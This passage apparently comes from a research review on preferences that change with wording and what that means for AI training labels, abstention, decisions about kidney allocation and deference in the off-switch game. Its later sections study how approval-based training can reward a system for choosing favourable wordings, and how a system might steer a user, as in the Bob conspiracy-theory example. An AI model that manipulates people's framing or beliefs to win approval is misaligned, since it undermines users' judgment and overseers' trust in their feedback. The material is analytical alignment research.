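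*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework that separates item difficulty from annotator bias and situational noise. It includes a check on whether a task has one truth for everyone or a different truth for each person. Both possibilities assume there is a truth for the person's answer to measure, so the check doesn't cover people who had no preference.

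People's comparisons of AI responses are unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They preferred the same response in only 17 of the 29 cases where they had originally called one "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". This makes the labels more reliable but discards the close cases instead of recording them as close.

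### Storing frames, ranges and missing rankings

The most flexible approach is to record who gave each verdict and the wording, order and answer format they saw. If everyone has answered under both wordings, developers can calculate all the other labels in the first table from these records. They still have to decide which frame to train on, or how to combine the frames.

Seemingly trivial details, such as how questions are arranged, can change the labels people give. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes research in which annotators called 40% of tweets offensive with one arrangement of the questions and 34% with another. Language models are a poor substitute for people when measuring such effects. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), asking two questions together lowered the share of texts that people called offensive by 6.0 percentage points but raised the share that models called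 offensive by 2.7 points.

An interval label for the running example would record Goldin and Reck's bounds, 0.30 and 0.80. Annotators can also supply ranges, as in *Judgment Sieve* (2023), where they mark all the ratings they find acceptable. Two people who both answer 20 to 80 find the case ambiguous. If one answers 10 to 20 and the other 80 to 90, they disagree, but the average of the midpoints is still 50.

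A third value, "unsettled", avoids forcing the 50 onto either side, but anyone who needs a decision still has to choose how to count them. In the example, leaving them out gives 60% approval and splitting them evenly gives 55%. McElfresh and colleagues show how this choice can change a result. Suppose X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose. If the same people can say they are undecided, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. If each undecided person then counts as half a vote for each option, Y wins by 8.5 to 7.5.

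An answer of "unsettled", like a choice to flip a coin between kidney patients, can have several causes, but a model may still learn something from it. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Gets the Kidney?* that language models rarely chose to flip a coin between patients, but did so more often after training on a small number of human decisions.

Partial rankings are most useful when people compare many options. But a reward model trained on them will still rank the missing pairs, because it gives every option a score. Suppose someone ranks A and B above C but can't rank A against B. The model's scores for A and B will depend on how often each comparison with C appears in the data, not on anything the person values. Leaving a pair out also makes it look as though nobody asked about it, so a dataset should have one code for "asked and unranked" and another for "never asked".

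### Sorting answers before combining them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences before they combine them. They distinguish four types:

| Type | What produced the answer | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view from whatever is salient | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
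| Measurement artefact | The person is confused or inattentive | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, although it may not be fully formed | Train on it |

Artefacts fit the error reading, while non-attitudes and constructed preferences fit the no-preference reading. None of these types fits imprecise values, so an answer from someone whose values don't settle a case would probably count as a constructed preference.

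The proposed checks compare a person's answers over time, across wordings, across orders and across related items. Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two to existing data from PRISM, in which people rate AI responses, and from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful).

Ghafouri and colleagues used text-similarity software to find similar prompts rated by the same person. They called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 20% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

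Similar prompts are not always equivalent, though. The PluriHarms comparisons used only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered just three pairs equivalent. They expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in each of the other four, so the 36% includes some people who noticed a real difference.

The PRISM figure is also hard to interpret. In a robustness check in the same paper, which used a much larger pool of comparisons, about 55% were inconsistent whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. If changes in wording caused the inconsistency, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. Many of the comparisons may involve different AI responses to the same prompt, which people can have good reason to rate differently. Of the 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts in the smaller pool, only 65 also had identical responses.

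Restricting the comparison to the same prompt, response and AI model left 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another was asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and gave it 87, then 54. That answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

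All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, as were 7 of the 8 factual cases and none of the other 18. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this pattern as support for their types, but they had assigned the types partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so greetings were very likely to count as non-attitudes. The ratings barely separate the two main types, with average gaps of 37 points for non-attitudes and 33 for constructed preferences.

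Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values. Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases for their inconsistency so, as they acknowledge, the percentages don't show how common each type is among all answers.

The test of wording used the three equivalent pairs of prompts in PluriHarms. In 17% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But some of the pairs differ in more than wording. In one pair, the first prompt asks which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs usually have, and the second asks where the chief executive studied. In another, only one prompt says that the person looking for software flaws won't exploit them.

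Even if we accept the pairs as equivalent, PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so we can't measure how much of the 17% would occur with identical wording and subtract it. PRISM has exact repeats but no controlled changes of wording.

### Leaving out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm. For each person and theme, they calculated

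inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of their ratings

They split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when panels came only from the consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half. The published figure probably adds the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed about one verdict in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

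The ratio may also make people look inconsistent when they are telling mild prompts from serious ones. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts at every level of harm. Someone who rates a mild privacy prompt at 10 and a serious one at 90 has higher variance within the theme than someone who rates both at 80, but is not being inconsistent. Dividing by the variance of the person's other ratings adjusts for how widely they use the scale, but someone who rates everything in a theme as equally bad will still tend to get a low ratio.

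The consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so filtering selects stricter raters as well as steadier ones. Some verdicts may have changed because filtering removed lenient views rather than noise. Comparing consistent and inconsistent annotators with the same average rating would help separate these explanations. Removing random halves of the group would also help, because PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts whose majorities could change easily. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they describe as an open question.

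### Averaging over the order of the options

Researchers who measure the preferences of language models have to decide what to record when an answer depends on order. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between outcomes labelled A and B, then swapped the labels and pooled the answers. It fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution. If a language model picks A in both orders, the pooled result is 50–50 and the two outcomes get roughly equal utilities. This convention would record each of the 50 people in the running example as indifferent.

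Mazeika and colleagues defend that interpretation with an example. GPT-4o always picked the first option when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000, whichever option came first. They conclude that picking the first option at $3,000 reflected indifference.

A hidden preference could produce the same answers. Suppose the car is worth $5,000 to the model, and appearing first adds the equivalent of $3,000 to an option. If the offer is $3,000, the car is worth only $2,000 more than the money, which is too little to outweigh the advantage of being first. If the offer is $10,000 or $1,000, the values differ by $5,000 or $4,000, so order doesn't change the choice. The answers would also fit a model that doesn't rank the car against amounts near $3,000. Raising the offer to $3,100 would be a better test, because an indifferent model should then take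 the money in both orders.

Their other evidence is that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. But averaging should help under any of these explanations, since it removes an influence unrelated to the outcomes.

Averaging the two orders can also hide real preferences. Suppose a model would choose *x* over *y* 73% of the time without an order effect, which is a score gap of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula, and appearing first adds 3 to an option's score. The model will choose *x* 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which looks close to indifference. *DIAL* (2026) gives each AI judge a separate term for order, which would recover the 73% if order has the same effect on every pair the judge compares.

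Researchers could also let models say that two options are equal. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges had to choose between two summaries shown in both orders. Depending on the judge, they picked the same position both times for 24% to 53% of pairs. The study also offered an "Equal" answer and counted "Equal" in both orders separately from "Equal" in only one. If picking the same position expresses indifference, judges should mostly switch to "Equal" in both orders on those pairs.

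Order doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a rule about sets of three options. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Models broke this rule even when the prompt and the order stayed fixed, and several hidden rankings predicted their choices better than one. That resembles the imprecision reading, which uses a set of value functions. But the violations don't by themselves refute Mazeika and colleagues' approach, because the rule assumes that all utilities are equally noisy, while their approach allows more noise for some outcomes than others.

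### What a dataset would have to contain

To compare the three readings later, researchers need each person's repeated answers under more than one wording. They should release each answer separately, with an annotator code, the date, the exact text, the order, the layout and the available answers. Those answers should include separate choices for "equal", "can't rank" and "not sure". For some pairs, the dataset should also include a slightly improved version of one option, which the small-improvement test requires.

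Annotators should also have a chance to reject their own answers. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled whether one sentence followed from another, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and others' explanations made sense. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after their peers checked them. Self-checking is safer for moral verdicts because a peer may reject an answer for expressing a different moral view.

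Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five annotators supply 10,000 answers for $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. Twenty repeats would reveal an annotator who answers at random, but they wouldn't measure an individual's retest floor precisely. If the true floor were 14%, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points.

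If each of the five annotators instead judged 100 cases twice under each of two wordings, the 1,500 extra answers would cost $750, or 15% of the original budget. The standard error for each person's floor under each wording would fall to about 3.5 points. Researchers should keep the inconsistent annotators in the released data, because the three readings differ mainly over such annotators.

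## When an AI system should decline to give a verdict

Whatever label developers record, the finished system still has to respond when a user asks about an act that people judge differently when the wording changes. It can abstain, which means declining to give a verdict.

The standard rule for abstaining comes from the computer scientist C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs *d*. If the most probable answer has probability *p*, giving it costs 1 − *p* on average, so the system should abstain when

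*p* < 1 − *d*

In the running example, 55% of answers are "permissible" when each wording supplies half of them. If the penalty is 0.3 for abstaining and 1 for a wrong verdict, the system should give a verdict only if at least 70% of answers agree, in either direction. Here it should abstain, because answering "permissible" would incur an average penalty of 0.45.

This calculation depends on what counts as an error. The figure of 0.55 is the chance of matching one answer picked at random. If the task is to report the majority verdict, a sample of 10,000 answers makes "permissible" almost certain to be correct, and the system should give it. If the task is to say whether the act is permissible, neither number applies, because the share of people who approve of an act is not the probability that it is permissible.

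### A range instead of a single rate

Goldin and Reck's bounds for the example run from 0.3 to 0.8. The average cost of each response depends on where in that range the true approval rate lies:

| Response | Rate of 0.3 | Rate of 0.55 | Rate of 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Permissible" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "Impermissible" | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Abstain | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

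Chow's rule requires a single probability, so we need another way to choose when we don't have one. A cautious developer could pick the response whose worst case is least bad, which is to abstain.

With the range, the system still abstains, but now because the best response depends on a rate that the data don't determine. When it used a single rate, it abstained because its best verdict was too likely to be wrong. The difference matters when abstaining carries a larger loss. If that loss were 0.5, a system using the single rate would answer "permissible", with an average loss of 0.45. A system comparing worst cases would still abstain, and would do so until the loss from abstaining reached 0.7.

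Whether more data could end the abstention depends on why the 50 people changed their verdict. If error explains the changes, the range reflects our ignorance of what they think. More answers under the same two wordings wouldn't narrow it. Evidence that the unfavourable wording had misled people might raise the estimate to 80%, and the system could then answer "permissible". If the true rate turned out to be 55%, the system should still abstain, because people would really disagree.

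If the 50 have imprecise values, they have no hidden verdict to discover. A larger study would measure more exactly how many people are unsettled, but we still wouldn't know which side to put them on. Chow's penalty for an error also doesn't apply to them in the usual way, since neither verdict misreports their values. If they instead have no underlying preference, further questions might lead them to form a view, but different questions might have led them to the opposite one.

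A system that abstains could still tell the user that half of the people asked changed their verdict when the wording changed. This is true whether the explanation is error, imprecise values or no underlying preference.

### When somebody has to get the kidney

Declining to give a verdict has effects. In the kidney scenarios, a patient who doesn't get the transplant is likely to die within a year, so if a system declines to choose between two patients and nobody else steps in, both will probably die. That is worse than giving the kidney to the wrong patient, so under Chow's rule the system should never abstain. The effects are less obvious when a system only gives advice, but someone who asks whether to report a colleague and gets no verdict may well do nothing. Passing the case to a person isn't neutral either, since that person's verdict may also depend on the wording.

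Under the error reading, a system that has to choose should pick the patient more likely to be the right choice. If the patients are unranked, there is no right choice to estimate, so the system needs a different rule.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed first discarding every option that isn't the best on at least one acceptable valuation. Wasting the kidney fails this test, because giving it to either patient is better on all of them. With more than two options, the test can also remove a compromise. Take three allocation policies scored on lives saved and on fairness, with an acceptable weight on lives of anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6:

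| Policy | Lives | Fairness | Value at 0.4 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

C beats A at a weight of 0.4 and beats B at 0.6, so neither rival beats C on every valuation. But C is never the best of the three, so Levi's test discards it. Levi allowed a second test among the remaining options, such as comparing worst cases. If we had compared worst cases from the start, C would have won. Someone who cares most about avoiding a bad result on any reasonable valuation might therefore prefer a weaker first test, which discards an option only if a single rival beats it on every valuation.

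When two patients remain after the first step, the system can pick one, randomise or follow a set procedure. Picking is risky because something irrelevant, such as which patient comes first on the form, may determine the choice. A coin flip avoids this and gives both patients the same chance. A procedure such as favouring whoever has waited longer is easier for outsiders to check, but people's values may not settle which procedure to use either.

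Robert Williams, in a paper on decision-making under indeterminacy, argues that a rational agent may settle the indeterminacy arbitrarily but must then let that decision constrain its later choices. A system that used a weight of 0.45 for one pair of patients would have to keep using it, which prevents the circular trades described earlier. But if a hospital had 1,000 kidneys to allocate, each between a younger and an older patient whose claims were unranked, a fixed weight could send all of them to the same age group. Separate coin flips would send about 500 to each group. Williams's account is about a single agent, whereas an institution that serves many people has reason, for fairness, to spread the effects of an arbitrary decision.

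Randomising doesn't make every option equally good, as a puzzle in Caspar Hare's "Take the Sugar" (2010) illustrates. In a version about kidneys, two patients have unranked claims, and a coin flip assigns one to a morning operation and the other to an afternoon one. Only one operation can go ahead, and the morning one has a slightly better chance of success. The system has to choose a time without knowing which patient is assigned to it.

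The morning slot seems the obvious choice, since each patient is equally likely to be in it and the operation is better. But the system also knows it would have no preference if it looked at the names, because a slightly better operation for one patient isn't enough to rank treating that patient above treating the other. Hare argues for taking the improvement. Levi's test gives the same result, because the morning slot's average value is higher on every valuation. A system that leaves the choice of patient to chance should therefore still accept any improvement that doesn't depend on which patient is chosen.

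### Why an optimiser can't recognise an unranked pair

To apply these rules, a system has to recognise that two options are unranked. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this because they are designed as optimisers.

One of the two standard ways developers handle several objectives is scalarised optimisation, in which the system weights each objective, adds up the weighted scores and picks the option with the best total. The software that plans a self-driving car's path usually combines safety, comfort and progress in this way. Because each option gets a single total, like the single score from a reward model, the system can't leave any two options unranked.

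In Pareto optimisation, the system lists every option that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another. The list may contain unranked options, but also equal ones and pairs where one option is clearly better. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the list, because only the second provides cake. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of possible policies for distributing donated livers. They could eliminate the policies that were worse on every objective, but left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

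A model's uncertainty doesn't show that options are unranked. Probabilities near 50–50 can mean that the options are equal or that the model lacks information. Chow's rule has the same limitation. With an abstention penalty of 0.3, a system abstains whenever the probability of "permissible" is between 0.3 and 0.7. If a small improvement to the act raised that probability from 0.50 to 0.52, the system would still abstain, so it would appear to pass the small-improvement test. But it would abstain because its risk of error was too high, even if the question had a correct answer.

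Wang describes three problems that follow:

- **Blockage.** Developers may believe that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct, but they can't build that belief into a system that needs exact weights. This would be true even if every expert on ethics agreed about the values.
- **Untrustworthiness.** If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between the war and his mother, we would think something was wrong with him. People may likewise hesitate to trust an agent that never finds a choice hard.
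- **Unreliability.** Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference while deliberating. Data on choices don't distinguish these cases, so a model trained on them can't reliably learn what the person values.

The third problem is the best supported, because the same difficulty affects almost every label discussed so far. The second is a prediction about how people would react, which Wang supports with a thought experiment but no data.

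Wang's proposed remedy is the ensemble of reward models mentioned earlier, which treats a choice as hard whenever the models disagree. The ensemble would rate two options as equal only if every model gave them equal scores. Because the models weight the objectives differently, the options would have to match on every objective, so the ensemble could never treat a loss on one objective as exactly balanced by a gain on another.

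Wang considers several objections. One is that ordinary software has never recognised hard choices, and nobody seems to mind. Wang accepts this but replies that AI agents have more general tasks and less direct supervision. Another objection is that language models can already say that a choice is hard. Wang answers that they are predicting text, not weighing objectives of their own. This distinction matters less for a system that only gives advice, because an accurate warning that a question is unsettled helps the user however the system produced it.

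Engineers also use robust optimisation to choose well when they don't know the correct weights. According to Wang, it differs from the ensemble in assuming that correct weights exist. But two systems could have the same weights and give the same answers, differing only in what their developers think the weights represent. Reward models trained on too little data would also disagree, so developers would have to set the weights from evidence about people's values, not from whatever differences happen to appear between training runs.

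Even a working ensemble would only identify the hard choices. The agent could then hand them to a person, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it preferred one option, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Wang doubts that any known technology allows the last of these, and warns that such an agent might come to pursue goals its developers never intended. Handing every hard choice to a person isn't always possible either, since a car that did so in traffic would be dangerous.

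### How often language models choose the coin

When McElfresh and colleagues let people choose between kidney patients by flipping a coin, people did so in about 30% of their answers. Dickerson and colleagues gave nine language models the same option, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models rarely took it. Offering other ways to express indecision, including four rewordings of the option, did not change the overall result.

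How often the models flipped the coin depended partly on the test setup. The models normally saw their earlier answers, as human participants would remember theirs. When Dickerson and colleagues removed this history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin in two cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so in one. Changing the order of the cases or the patients made almost no difference to how often models flipped. Making the output much more random led GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose the coin almost every time, but they also often produced gibberish, so this isn't a usable way to get a model to abstain.

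Models varied less than people even without a coin. Across 14 cases, 17% of human choices went to the less popular patient, against 0.2% to 6% for the models in the comparison. These figures compare a group of people with repeated answers from each model. Dickerson and colleagues defend this as the relevant comparison when a hospital or company would put all its questions to a single system.

They also tried training as a remedy. For each of 132 people who had the option of flipping a coin, they trained four smaller models on 30 of the person's decisions and tested them on the other 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45% to 66% accuracy at predicting people's answers. A simple neural network trained only on the same data reached 67%.

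None of the four models flipped the coin before training. All of them did afterwards, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. If people in this dataset flipped about as often as in the earlier study, about 30% of random flips would have matched a person's, so the trained models' rate of below 40% is not much better than chance.

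Part of the difficulty is that people differ. In a separate test, neural networks fitted to 20 answers from one person predicted that person's other 20 with 76% accuracy. Showing language models the same 20 answers as examples hardly helped, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48% to 44%. A system trained on everyone's answers may learn roughly how often to abstain without learning when a particular user would want it to. Copying human coin flips may also be the wrong goal, because some people flip a coin when they think chance is the fairest way to decide.

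### When the system's own verdict depends on the wording

A language model's moral advice can also depend on how the user phrases the question. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to imitate people's decisions. Dolan (2025) describes their four studies in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine conflicts between self-interest and the good of a group.

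In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", even when an equivalent question called for "yes". A model that answered "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet?" would give opposite advice about the same choice.

In the second study, Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. Both biases remained in the models, while people's answers were fairly stable. The third study found the same pattern in everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o did not share the tendency to say "no".

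The fourth study looked for the cause by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The original version, trained only to predict text, did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. This suggests that chatbot training can introduce the problem, though the evidence comes from a single family of models. Maier told Dolan that developers can't detect such biases just by asking people how good a response is. A person who sees one question and one answer can't tell that the opposite question would have received the same answer.

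A developer could turn this into a test for abstaining. The system would put the question to itself in both forms and give a verdict only if the two answers recommended the same act. Like the tests on people, this one needs a retest floor. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers made 1,000 requests for advice on each of two trolley cases:

| Model and case | Yes | No | Evaded the question | Refused |
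|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pulling the lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, pulling the lever | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, pushing the man | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, pushing the man | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Two randomly chosen GPT-4o answers about the lever would include one "yes" and one "no" about 25% of the time, so asking once in each form would make some ordinary variation look like a wording effect. o1-mini would easily pass the test on the lever, but its consistency doesn't show that the moral question is settled.

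Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that models' responses could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. The size of the problem varies between models, though. When Dickerson and colleagues described the second kidney patient first, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in five of the 14 cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's never changed.

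In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles and then about specific situations. They report that small changes to a prompt often reversed a model's choice. But some of these changes altered the facts. In one question, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and in a later version a car swerves into two people to save five. A model that answers these differently may be responding to the extra death rather than to the framing.

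In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to judge a dilemma, and the researchers used a standard follow-up prompt to make them choose. This allowed a direct comparison with people, but it doesn't show when the models would have declined. Users can press for an answer in the same way, so a realistic test of abstention should include at least one such follow-up. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, whose rates of abstention and sensitivity to wording could be quite different.

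### What the companies ask of their models

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its Claude models to approach ethics without dogmatism, to stay uncertain between competing moral views, and generally not to volunteer opinions on heated issues. It also allows that ethics may be indeterminate, but doesn't try to settle whether it is. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to be objective by default and to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly.

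This guidance works best when people firmly disagree. If 50 people always say "permissible" and 50 always say "impermissible", a fair summary of both positions gives the user what they need. If the same 100 people change their verdicts when the wording changes, that summary would mislead the user into thinking there are two settled camps. The system would do better to show the user both wordings and ask whether their verdict changes.

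## Handing the decision to people whose answer depends on the question

A system can defer to a person or an institution instead of giving its own verdict. The person may have information the system lacks, such as how much they value one outcome over another. Or the decision may be theirs to make, whether or not they make it well.

One of these reasons can apply without the other. If a patient with lung cancer prefers surgery when the doctor quotes survival rates and radiation when the doctor quotes death rates, the doctor learns little from either answer about what the patient values. But the patient still has the right to choose the treatment.

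### What an answer is worth

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot that serves a person gains by letting that person overrule it. The robot is considering an act whose value to the person, *U*, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the act and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. If π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an act of value *U*, the gain from waiting is

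E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E stands for the average over the values the robot considers possible.

Suppose the act is worth +1 or −1 with equal odds. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. Someone who judges correctly 90% of the time allows a good act with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Someone whose answer depends only on the wording allows good and bad acts equally often, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.

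Asking such a person can also do harm. If the act is 80% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 0.6. Waiting for the accurate judge raises this to 0.7, but asking the other person with an unfavourable wording lowers it to 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the answer is unrelated to the act's value, asking never beats the better of acting and stopping. They give a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone a robot shouldn't defer to.

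Most frame-dependent people are not like this, though. On the error reading, the wording changes a person's answer only if the act's value is close to zero. Suppose the act is equally likely to be worth −3, −1, +1 or +3, and the favourable wording makes it seem 2 points better than it is. The person wrongly allows the act if it is worth −1 but still blocks it if it is worth −3. Waiting for the person's answer is worth 0.75 on average, compared with 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for not asking.

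The value of asking also depends on whom the system asks. If acts are again worth +1 or −1, a group might contain equal numbers of people who follow the wording and people who give the same answer under both wordings and are right 90% of the time. Asking one random person once is then worth 0.2. A "yes" is 90% likely to be right under the unfavourable wording, because only people who judge for themselves give it, but only 63% likely to be right under the favourable wording. Asking the same person under both wordings doesn't by itself raise the average value, but it identifies the people who follow the wording. If the system then asks a second person whenever the first person's two answers conflict, the value rises to 0.3.

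These figures depend on simple assumptions about what the robot believes and how people err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops such assumptions and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics, whatever the robot believes and however irrational the person is. But in both versions of the game, the act has a definite value to the person.

### When the act's value is a range

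On the imprecision reading, the act may have no single value. If the weightings a person finds acceptable put it anywhere from −1 to +1, they have no correct answer to report, so we can't say how accurate they are.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose a cautious rule for people with several possible valuations. A system's behaviour is "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every valuation the person could come to have. If doing nothing is worth 0, an act worth between 0.2 and 1 passes without the system having to ask. An act worth between −1 and +1 fails, and asking first doesn't help if the answer depends on the wording, because the person could approve an act that is worse than doing nothing under some acceptable valuation.

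Under this rule, doing nothing is sometimes the only option that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest this may be a reason to reconsider building the system. In the kidney cases, giving the kidney to either patient passes, so the system still has to pick one.

If the act's value is a range, the main remaining reason to ask the person is that the decision is theirs. This is a good reason when the choice concerns their own treatment or career, but a user who asks which of two strangers should get a kidney has no such claim to the decision. Even a patient's right to choose does little to justify an answer that the system got by picking the wording.

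### Approval without persuasion

In the running example, 80 people in 100 approve of the act under the favourable wording and 30 under the unfavourable one. A system that needs approval can therefore get it from 50 more people by choosing the favourable wording, without lying, offering an argument or changing anyone's values. If developers reward a system for approval, training could favour such wordings even if nobody intended it.

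In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a similar incentive. If developers let a system's goals depend on context, such as the user's instructions, but the system still adds up its rewards across all contexts, it gains by steering users towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. They suggest designing the system to have no preference between sequences of contexts, though they say it is unclear how to do this at scale. Applied to wording, such a design would remove the incentive to seek approval, but developers would still have to choose a wording.

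Carroll and colleagues model this kind of influence by giving a person a different reward function in each "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects their evaluations. In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will expose him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Bob would not have wanted this beforehand, but afterwards he wants it to continue.

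They call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They compare eight objectives for such cases and find a flaw in each. Six of them apply to frame-dependent verdicts as follows:

| Whose evaluation counts | Problem that Carroll and colleagues find | Applied to a frame-dependent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The person at the start | Can lock in a view they would later give up | Keeps whichever answer the first wording produced |
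| The person at each moment | Can reward changing them, as with Bob | Rewards wordings that keep them satisfied |
| The person at the end | Rewards any influence that wins approval afterwards | Rewards the favourable wording |
| The person as they would have been without the system | Rules out helping them improve on that view | They may have had no view if nobody had asked |
| One privileged version of the person | Somebody has to choose which version | Somebody has to choose which wording to trust |
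| Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction | Blocks the act whenever the wordings disagree |

These small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The third row, however, describes a common practice. In RLHF, people judge responses after reading them, which Carroll and colleagues consider closest to rewarding the person's final evaluation. Making a system plan less far ahead wouldn't solve the problem, because a question's wording can affect the answer to that same question.

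Framing differs most from Bob's case in the fourth row. We can imagine what Bob would have thought if the system had left him alone. But every question has to be worded somehow, so there may be no uninfluenced answer to compare with.

### Ways of putting the question

A system that can't avoid influencing the answer can still limit its control over it.

| Way of asking | Reading that best supports it | Main cost |
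|---|---|---|
| Show both wordings | Error, because comparing them may expose a mistake | One wording still comes first, and the person may not settle on an answer |
| Tell the person that answers change with the wording | No preference, because they may take a first reaction for a settled view | They may lose confidence in a sound judgment |
| Let them commit after seeing this | Imprecision or no preference, because there may be no earlier answer to recover | If there was one, they may commit to a mistake |
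| Let them reverse the choice | Error, because they can correct it later | Many acts are irreversible, and a new wording may cause the reversal |
| Send it to an institution with a fixed procedure | Imprecision, because people's values may not settle the case | The procedure may ignore differences between people |

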